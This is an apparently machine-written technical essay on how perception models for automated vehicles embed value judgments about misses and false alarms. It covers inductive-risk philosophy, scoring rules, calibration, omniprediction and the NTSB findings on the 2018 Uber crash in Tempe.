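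Pathologists evaluated the slides from the female rats three times and got different results. The second evaluation, in 1980, was for the US Environmental Protection Agency. For the third, in 1990, the paper industry commissioned seven pathologists, who disagreed so much about the slides that they classified them by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline slide as harmless misses some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and can lead to weak regulation. A pathologist who counts them all as cancerous produces false positives, which can cause industry unnecessary expense. Regulators relied heavily on this study, and Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 evaluation.

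Blinding could not fully work here, because the slides from rats on the two higher doses also showed signs of acute liver damage that a pathologist would recognise. Most of the borderline cases came from those two groups. Blinding normally helps because any tendency to over-count or under-count then affects treated and untreated rats alike.

Douglas bases her reply to Jeffrey on this point. If scientists settle borderline cases before they compute a probability, the people who use the probability never learn that there was a choice, so they can't apply their own values to it. Douglas also argues that values may play only what she calls an indirect role, by affecting how much evidence a scientist demands when an error would be harmful. A pathologist who sees a tumour because she wants to see one gives values a direct role in deciding what is true, which Douglas rules out.

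Perception models learn from labels that involve similar choices. The people who write an annotation guide have to decide whether a faint shape 60 metres away gets a box, and whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If annotators leave out doubtful shapes, the network learns to treat such shapes as background. Its probabilities can then match the labels perfectly and still understate the chance that a real object is there. Defining an error also involves a choice, since the matching distance determines which misplaced boxes count as misses and phantoms.

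*(Non)-neutrality of science and algorithms* (2020) makes this point about classifiers in general, starting from particle physics, where researchers must choose between losing real signals and accepting false alarms. According to the paper, even defining the two errors involves a compromise between them. One of its examples is SKYNET, a US National Security Agency program that assessed people in Pakistan for links to terrorism. According to a leak, SKYNET's false positive rate was between 0.008% and 0.18%, which would be 80 to 1,800 people wrongly flagged per million.

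Drawing conclusions from benchmark results also carries inductive risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which models predicted people's life outcomes poorly. Wrongly concluding that such outcomes are unpredictable could deprive people of effective policies, while the opposite mistake could waste public money on algorithms that don't work. Concluding from a detection score that a detector is good enough for the road carries the same kind of risk.

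The idea that science should be free of such values appears to have lost ground among philosophers since 2000, according to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). It still has defenders in risk assessment, who want analysts to aim only for a correct picture of the world and to leave values to a separate, structured decision analysis. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument had flaws, but argues that practical constraints, including the form in which scientific advisers have to report their results, make value judgments unavoidable for them. A detector's interface also restricts how results are reported. If the planner accepts only a list of boxes, somebody has to decide how uncertain a detection can be and still be included.

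### The case for explicit weights

Supporters of decision-aware training can argue that if every perception model reflects some judgment about harm, leaving the penalties out of training only hides that judgment. For example, mAP gives a cone as much weight as a bicycle and a false detection behind the car as much weight as one ahead, and few engineers would defend those weights if someone proposed them openly.

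A fixed confidence cut-off implies a ratio that anyone can calculate. If confidence is a calibrated probability and the planner brakes for every object it receives, a cut-off of $t$ is optimal only when

$$\frac{\text{regret of a miss}}{\text{regret of a phantom}} = \frac{1-t}{t}.$$

| Cut-off | A miss counts as much as |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 phantom |
| 0.3 | 2.3 phantoms |
| 0.05 | 19 phantoms |
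| 0.005 | 199 phantoms |

The 0.3 cut-off in Schreier and colleagues' pipeline therefore implies that a missed obstacle is 2.3 times as bad as a phantom one. They probably didn't choose it for that reason, and nothing in the pipeline presents it as a decision about harm.

Accuracy training isn't neutral either when a model can't get everything right. In the two-model example, P's squared error is 0.000004 in the scenes it gets wrong, 100 times lower than Q's 0.0004 in the scenes Q gets wrong. Training on squared error therefore favors P, as does a penalty of 100, while a penalty of 1,000 favors Q. A developer who believed the higher penalty was right, but trained on squared error to keep value judgments out, would get P instead of Q.

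Rudner wanted value judgments in the open. He thought objectivity required scientists to be precise about which ones they were making and which ones they should make. Refusing to look at them, he wrote, leaves them to be made "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". A penalty of 100 in a loss function makes such a judgment precise, so a company can publish it and change it, and a regulator can ask why it isn't 1,000.

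This side of the argument seems stronger, but an explicit number is useful to a reviewer only if it has the effect it appears to have.

In the braking example, training with SPO+ on recorded outcomes ignores the size of the penalty, so finding a penalty of 1,000 in the code should not reassure a reviewer. When engineers infer the weights from a demonstrator's driving, nobody has chosen the ratio. A reviewer therefore needs to test the trained model's behavior as well as read the numbers used to train it.

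### What a later change of penalty can't repair

A penalty set explicitly in the planner is easy to change, but its effect on a trained perception model is harder to change. Suppose a company trains a model on the decision loss with a penalty of 100, and the model learns to output 0.001 for every scene with a risk below 0.05. These outputs cause no regret, because driving on is the right action in all those scenes.

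A regulator then persuades the company to raise the penalty to 1,000, which lowers the planner's threshold to 0.005. In a scene with a true risk of 0.04, the model still outputs 0.001 and the car still drives on, with an expected loss of 40 compared with 5 for braking. The engineers could lower the threshold below 0.001, but the car would then brake on empty roads too. No planner setting can separate scenes for which the perception model gives the same output. The company has to retrain the model and may need new data.

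A model trained for accuracy can fail the same regulator, as Model P does by reporting a risk of 0.004 where the true risk is 0.006. But squared error rewards a network for distinguishing a risk of 0.04 from a risk of zero whatever the penalty is, while a decision loss with a threshold of 0.05 does not. The defence of explicit weights is therefore strongest when the penalties are settled before training and the company retrains whenever they change. It is much weaker if people assume that the judgment about harm enters only through the number in the planner.

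This also limits the argument that a perception model has just one user. A planner with a new penalty is in effect a new user, because it receives output that was prepared for a planner with the old penalty.

### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The case is relevant here because the engineers had set a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards at the point where the perception output is passed to braking, although nothing in the report's account of the system involves decision-aware training.

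The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the next lane |
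| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the system reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell that she was crossing. It treated objects of the class "other" as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The design also didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The designers may not have weighed harms when they set these rules, but in practice the rules treated failing to recognize someone crossing in an unexpected place as a minor harm.

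At 1.2 seconds the system recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

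After that second, the system still couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design didn't allow maximum braking just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph (63 km/h). As in the TIP experiment, the rule didn't favor braking hard for a collision the car couldn't avoid.

The recorded speeds give a rough estimate of each choice's contribution. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres away and needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Immediate braking at that rate would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, but with the jerk limit the car would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. At the first detection, the car was about 110 metres away and could have stopped comfortably at 2 m/s² in just under 100 metres. Most of the opportunity to stop was therefore lost in the four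 seconds when the system had detected her but had the wrong description of what she was doing.

Whether the one-second delay was reasonable depended on how attentive the operator was. Using the numbers from the braking example, suppose the delay turns every real emergency into a collision unless the operator steps in. With an operator who prevents nine out of ten collisions, the delay adds an average regret of 9.5 per real emergency and saves 5 per false alarm, so it is reasonable if there are at least two false alarms for each real emergency. With a distracted operator who prevents none, it adds 95 per real emergency, so there would have to be at least 19 false alarms for each one.

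The operator in Tempe was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency, the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that Uber had increased the risk by switching off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to use the maximum allowed braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

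The case supports both sides of the argument about explicit weights. Investigators could identify the one-second delay and the braking limits because engineers had written them as rules. If the detector had instead been trained with a loss that lowered its confidence in doubtful objects, investigators might have found only a low confidence score that they couldn't trace to a decision. But the rules were just as explicit before the crash, and nobody corrected them in time.

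### Who has to justify the numbers

The NTSB found that nobody outside the company had an adequate way to check such choices. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, had published three versions of its policy on automated vehicles, but the guidance provided no way to evaluate an automated driving system. Some states had written their own requirements for testing. The NTSB (2019) made recommendations to NHTSA, Arizona, the association of state motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and sent its findings to the acting head of NHTSA that December. These findings describe the position in 2019 and concern managing safety risks in general, not the penalties inside a loss function.

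Companies can easily lose track of who is responsible for those penalties. One team writes the annotation guide, another chooses the detector's loss and cut-off, and a third sets the planner's costs. Each can regard its choice as technical and assume that someone else has weighed the harms. Douglas rejects this defence for scientists, arguing that they share responsibility for the predictable consequences of being wrong because people act on what scientists tell them. The same reasoning applies to engineers whose detector determines what a planner can respond to.

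Steele also relies on a difference between private and public decisions. A driver who brakes late for the passengers' comfort decides for one car on one occasion, but a company that builds the same preference into a fleet decides for everyone who crosses the road in front of its cars. Those people have no say in the penalty, which is a good reason to expect the company to justify its choice by more than its customers' comfort.

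Such a justification would have to cover the penalties used in training and how heavily each stage weighs a miss against a phantom, including the weighting that a cut-off implies. It would also have to explain who bears each kind of harm. If a company raises the penalty in its planner but keeps the old detector, it still has to defend the penalty used to train that detector, because it still affects which people the car detects.

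## Keeping perception usable for many decisions

Suppose a company trains a perception model only on the decision loss from the braking example, with its threshold of 0.05. If the true risk is 0.06, the model can output 0.9 without increasing the loss, because the car correctly brakes either way.

In winter the same car drives on ice, where hard braking can cause a skid, so the engineers raise the loss for braking from 5 to 50. The loss for a hit is still 100, so the threshold for braking is now 0.5. At a true risk of 0.06, driving on has an expected loss of 6 and braking has a loss of 50. The reported risk of 0.9 makes the car brake, with a regret of 44. A report of 0.06 would have led to the right action on both roads.

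If the true risk is $p$ and the model reports $q$, the car makes a mistake only when its threshold $t$ lies between $p$ and $q$. If a hit counts as a loss of 100, the mistake has a regret of $100\,|t - p|$. Reporting 0.9 for a risk of 0.06 therefore does no harm at a threshold of 0.05, but it would cause mistakes at almost every threshold an engineer might adopt later.

### Losses that reward the true probability

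Jeffrey proposed reporting the probability and letting whoever uses it weigh the stakes. Training a model to do this requires a proper scoring rule, a loss whose expected value is lowest when the model outputs the true probability. Squared error, which forecasters call the Brier score, is one such rule. If the true risk is 0.06, the expected squared error is 0.056 for an output of 0.06 and 0.762 for an output of 0.9. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened, is another proper scoring rule.

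These losses contain no penalty for a collision, so they look neutral between decisions, but they aren't. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way of comparing forecasters that covers both proper scoring rules and simple choices between two actions. For a yes-or-no outcome $y$, a proper score is a weighted sum of the regrets at every possible threshold:

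$$\ell(q, y) = \int_0^1 w(t)\,L_t(q, y)\,dt, \qquad L_t(q,y) = \begin{cases} 1-t & \text{if } y = 1 \text{ and } q < t\\ t & \text{if } y = 0 \text{ and } q \ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

At $t = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.95 for a miss and 0.05 for a needless stop, the same 95-to-5 ratio as in the braking example. The weight $w(t)$ determines how much each threshold counts. For squared error, it is 2 at every threshold. For log loss, it is $1/(t(1-t))$, which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, 21 at 0.05 and 201 at 0.005.

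The choice of scoring rule can change which model scores better. Of the two small models from the previous section, P reports a risk of 0.004 where the true risk is 0.006, and Q reports 0.04 where it is 0.06. If P makes its error in 20 times as many scenes as Q does, squared error still favours P by a factor of 5, while log loss favours Q by a factor of about 2. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) also notes that the two scores can rank forecasting rules differently. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) finds no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule over another.

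Training at a single threshold uses the same formula with all the weight at $t = 0.05$. That loss is proper, because reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss. But it isn't *strictly* proper, because any other number on the same side of 0.05 as the true probability gives the same expected loss.

An evaluator can also choose the weights explicitly, as *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) does for medical risk models. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) responds to a complaint from medicine that the Brier score counts thresholds no clinician would use. It averages regret only over a plausible range of cost ratios. Plain accuracy is a cruder measure, but it is common. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and at two of them more than half the papers used accuracy.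 Accuracy puts all the weight on a threshold of 0.5, so it treats a needless stop as being as bad as a collision.

Restricting the range can hide errors. For hit penalties between 100 and 1,000 on a dry road, the range would be 0.005 to 0.05. Scoring only within that range gives no penalty for reporting a risk of 0.06 as 0.9, so it would not reveal the failure on ice.

The formula also lets outside reviewers estimate a model's score without seeing its probabilities, because $L_t$ depends on the report only through whether it reaches $t$. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) builds an unbiased estimate from these yes-or-no answers, though with more variance. A company that wouldn't share its detector's raw output might agree to this kind of test.

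### Calibration for a set of decisions

A model is calibrated if, among all scenes where it reports a 0.3 probability of an obstacle, 30% contain one, and likewise for every other probability. This matters to a planner because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains, no rule for turning calibrated predictions into actions does better than treating the predictions as true. The paper also measures miscalibration by the payoff a decision maker loses by treating predictions as true.

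Calibration can't restore distinctions that the model has lost. Suppose the decision-trained model outputs a risk of 0.9 for two equally common kinds of scene, one with a true risk of 0.06 and one with 0.9. On ice, the car brakes in both, with an average regret of 22. Recalibration changes the output to the true average, 0.48, which is below the braking threshold of 0.5. The car then drives on in both, and the average regret falls only to 20.

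With many classes, full calibration is also out of reach, because the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask for less. Their decision calibration requires that a set of decision makers can correctly predict their own average losses. For every loss $\ell$ in the set and every decision rule $\delta$ that is optimal for some loss in the set,

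$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, \delta(\hat p(X)))\bigr],$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y$ an outcome drawn from the prediction $\hat p(X)$. Two guarantees follow. Nobody in the set could do better by borrowing another member's decision rule, and each member knows in advance what its decisions will cost on average.

Zhao and colleagues take the set to be all losses with at most a given number of actions $K$. The data needed then grow only polynomially with the number of actions and classes. Their algorithm repairs an existing model in a loop:

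1. Divide the predictions into $K$ regions, one for each action, choosing the division that exposes the largest average error.
2. Shift the predictions in each region by that region's average error.
3. Repeat until no division exposes an error above the tolerance.

The exact search in step 1 is hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, and Zhao and colleagues use a smoothed version that works with gradient descent.

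Zhao and colleagues tested the method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, with 500 randomly generated loss functions. After about five rounds, the predicted losses were much closer to the real ones, but the decisions improved only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. On ImageNet, with 1,000 categories, the benefit was smaller and the method overfitted more easily. They warn that the guarantee applies to averages over a population, not to an individual patient. Similarly, a car's predicted losses can be correct on average over a million scenes but badly wrong in one rare kind of scene.

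### Omniprediction

A model that reports the same average risk everywhere is perfectly calibrated and useless. Omniprediction excludes it by adding competitors. Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, ask for one model that, for every loss in a class $\mathcal L$, does about as well as the best competitor chosen specifically for that loss. In the notation of Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, the condition is

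$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(k_\ell(p(x)), y)\bigr] \le \min_{h \in \mathcal H} \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(h(x), y)\bigr] + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } \ell \in \mathcal L.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of competitors, such as all linear models, and $k_\ell$ picks the best action as if $p(x)$ were the true probability. When the penalties change, only $k_\ell$ changes, so the model doesn't need new data or retraining.

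Gopalan and colleagues use an example to show why an ordinary model can't do this. The true probability is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$, and the competitors are classifiers with straight-line boundaries. The best boundary is $x_2 = x_1$ at a threshold of 0.5 and $x_2 = 4x_1$ at 0.2. These lines have different slopes, so no adjustment of one classifier's output produces the other, and an omnipredictor has to be more complex than any of its competitors.

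Their construction trains the model to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups, a property called multicalibration that comes from fairness research. It covers convex losses that don't change too steeply, but not non-convex losses in general. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) replaced multicalibration with weaker conditions for some losses, but its method still needed far more data than training on a single loss. According to Okoroafor and colleagues, the number of examples grew as $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a single loss. Halving the shortfall $\varepsilon$ would therefore take 1,024 times as much data instead of four times.

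Work in 2025 closed most of that gap. Okoroafor and colleagues showed that a weaker form of calibration, checked only at thresholds, is enough for omniprediction, which then needs hardly more data than minimising a single loss. For data from a fixed distribution, their result covers all bounded proper losses. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) also achieves the single-loss rate, up to logarithmic factors.

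*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, October 2026) proves a negative result for models that must predict one case after another with no assumption about how the cases arise. No such model can perform nearly as well as its competitors on all bounded proper losses at once, even if the only competitors are $x$ and $x + \tfrac14$. After $T$ rounds, it is at least $T/12$ behind on some loss, so its worst average shortfall stays at least $1/12$ per round. The proof works because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, and an adversary can pick the threshold after seeing the outcomes.

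A braking decision has such a jump. Naming the thresholds beforehand avoids the problem. For a finite list $\mathcal L$ of bounded losses, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T\log(|\mathcal H||\mathcal L|)}$. With 1,000 competitors, going from 10 losses to 1,000 raises this bound by only about 22%. Liu and colleagues also obtain a rate of about $T^{1/3}$ for all "mixable" proper losses, a family that includes squared error and log loss but not losses with hard thresholds.

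*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) adds that an omnipredictor's guarantee still holds if every estimate moves towards the true probability without overshooting it. This property would matter for software updates.

### From one probability to a whole scene

Most of these guarantees cover a single yes-or-no outcome. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) extends the definition to $k$ classes, but for a road scene $k$ would be very large. Even if a scene were described only by which of 200 patches of road are occupied, there would be $2^{200}$ possible scenes, or about $10^{60}$.

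Treating each patch separately avoids the large number of combinations but loses information about which patches are blocked together. Suppose a car can pass on the left or on the right, and each side is blocked with a probability of 0.5. If the obstacle is a van that blocks one side, but it is uncertain which, the other side is always free. If the obstacle is a barrier that may or may not cross the whole road, both sides are blocked half the time. The probability for each side is the same in both cases, but the car needs to be ready to stop only in the second.

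Many planners accept only a single list of boxes, but any single best guess suits some decisions better than others. For example, the vehicle ahead might be 30 metres away with probability 0.6 or 10 metres away with probability 0.4. The guess that minimises expected squared error is 22 metres, where there is certainly no vehicle. Guessing 30 metres minimises expected absolute error, but 10 metres would be a better guess for avoiding a collision.

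A planner could instead receive several scenes sampled from the perception model, evaluate each path in every scene, and average the results, which is how TIP estimates expected utility. This keeps the connection between the left and right sides, but the planner has to evaluate every path many times. The definitions above also all assume that the outcome doesn't depend on the action, but a pedestrian may well wait because the car didn't slow down.

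### Do many goals favour truthful perception?

Researchers who study animal perception have debated a similar question. Donald Hoffman and colleagues argued that natural selection favours perception tuned to usefulness over accurate perception. In their evolutionary simulations, accurate perception nearly always died out. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that the simulated animals had only one task.

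Their example is a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. When choosing where to lay eggs, the frog doesn't need to distinguish very fresh pools from very salty ones. But if the best fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog that can't tell these pools apart can't find the larvae.

In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and each agent sees every amount as either red or green. The agent knows the current payoff of each amount, works out which colour has the higher average payoff, and takes something of that colour. Its colours stay fixed while the payoffs change between choices. Perception counts as truthful if a single cut separates the colours, for example red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Each generation has 1,000 agents that make 100 choices, and the more successful ones leave more offspring, with occasional mutations. Each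 condition ran 1,000 times for 1,500 generations.

| Number of different tasks | Runs in which truthful perception became most common |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% is mostly luck, from tasks where the valuable amounts happened to lie at one end of the scale.

The number of tasks mattered less than how different they were. With only two tasks, truthful perception won in every run when their payoffs barely overlapped, in 91% of runs when the overlap was about one half, and in about 10% when the tasks were nearly identical.

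This supports the case for accuracy when one fixed perception model has to serve planners with very different cost functions. But splitting 11 amounts at one point, with their order preserved, is far from describing a street correctly. The result also depends on perception staying the same from task to task. If a company trained a separate output for each planner, nothing would push those outputs towards the truth. Berke and colleagues argue that their result extends to richer environments only while tasks outnumber the dimensions of perception, but they didn't simulate such environments. A large network has so many dimensions that it may not meet this condition.

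### Adding a decision term to an accuracy loss

A developer who wants both properties can train on squared error plus a small multiple of the regret at today's threshold. For a single probability, the weights $w(t)$ of the two losses add up, so the sum is still a proper score and reporting the true probability is still optimal. The extra term matters only when the model can't be right everywhere, as when it is misspecified.

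The earlier pedestrian example shows the effect. The true risk is $z^2$, but the model can only fit a straight line. The loss is 1,000 for a hit, 5 for braking on a dry road, and 50 for braking on ice, so the risk thresholds for braking are 0.005 on a dry road and 0.05 on ice.

| Line fitted to | Mean squared error | Regret, dry road | Regret, ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | 0.0056 | 1.06 | 0.01 |
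| Squared error + 0.01 × dry-road regret | 0.0074 | 0.055 | 1.13 |
| Dry-road regret only, slope 1 | 0.0157 | 0 | 2.18 |
| Dry-road regret only, slope 0.1 | 0.155 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Regret on both roads | 0.088 | 0 | 0 |

The small decision term removes 95% of the regret on the dry road. The accuracy term rules out the very flat line, which works perfectly on the dry road but very badly on ice. But the mixture is much worse on ice than squared error alone, which would be slightly better overall if the car spent half its time on ice.

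Training for both roads gives zero regret on both, since a straight line can pass through two chosen points, but it doesn't make the predicted risks accurate. The line gives a risk of only 0.28 for a pedestrian directly in the path, so at a threshold of 0.5 the car would never brake for anyone.

There is little evidence from driving. The closest test is McAllister and colleagues' experiment in CARLA, where training on an accuracy loss with control-based weights led to fewer collisions than training on either accuracy or control error alone. They used the same controller for training and testing, so the experiment can't show whether the predictor would have worked with a different one.

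### Testing with several planners

Existing results better support scoring a detector with several planners. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a different detector worked best with each of the two planners. Cong and Luong found that choosing frames by PKL worked well for the planner used to compute it but poorly for a separate braking controller.

Berke and colleagues' second experiment suggests picking planners that differ as much as possible, since five similar ones may add little. For driving, that could mean a comfort-first and a safety-first planner, each with dry-road and ice penalties, for four planners in total. A report should give each planner's score as well as the average, which can hide that the detector is dangerous for one of them. Using several planners adds little work offline, but at the pace of Schreier and colleagues' simulations, closed-loop tests with all four would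 take 12 days per detector.

The penalties can be kept in a separate, versioned file that gives a reason for each value. The record for each trained model would then name the version used in its loss, its confidence cut-off and its tests. No experiment seems to show that such records prevent accidents, and Uber's explicit rules did not prevent the crash in Tempe. But an engineer who changes the braking penalty from 5 to 50 could at least see from the records that the perception model was trained and tested only with the old value.

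That engineer also has to choose the right test. Replaying old scenes and checking where the car's action changes would miss the failure at the start of this section, because the car brakes at a reported risk of 0.9 both before and after the change. To find the error, someone has to count how many of the scenes with reported risks above 0.5 actually contained an obstacle.
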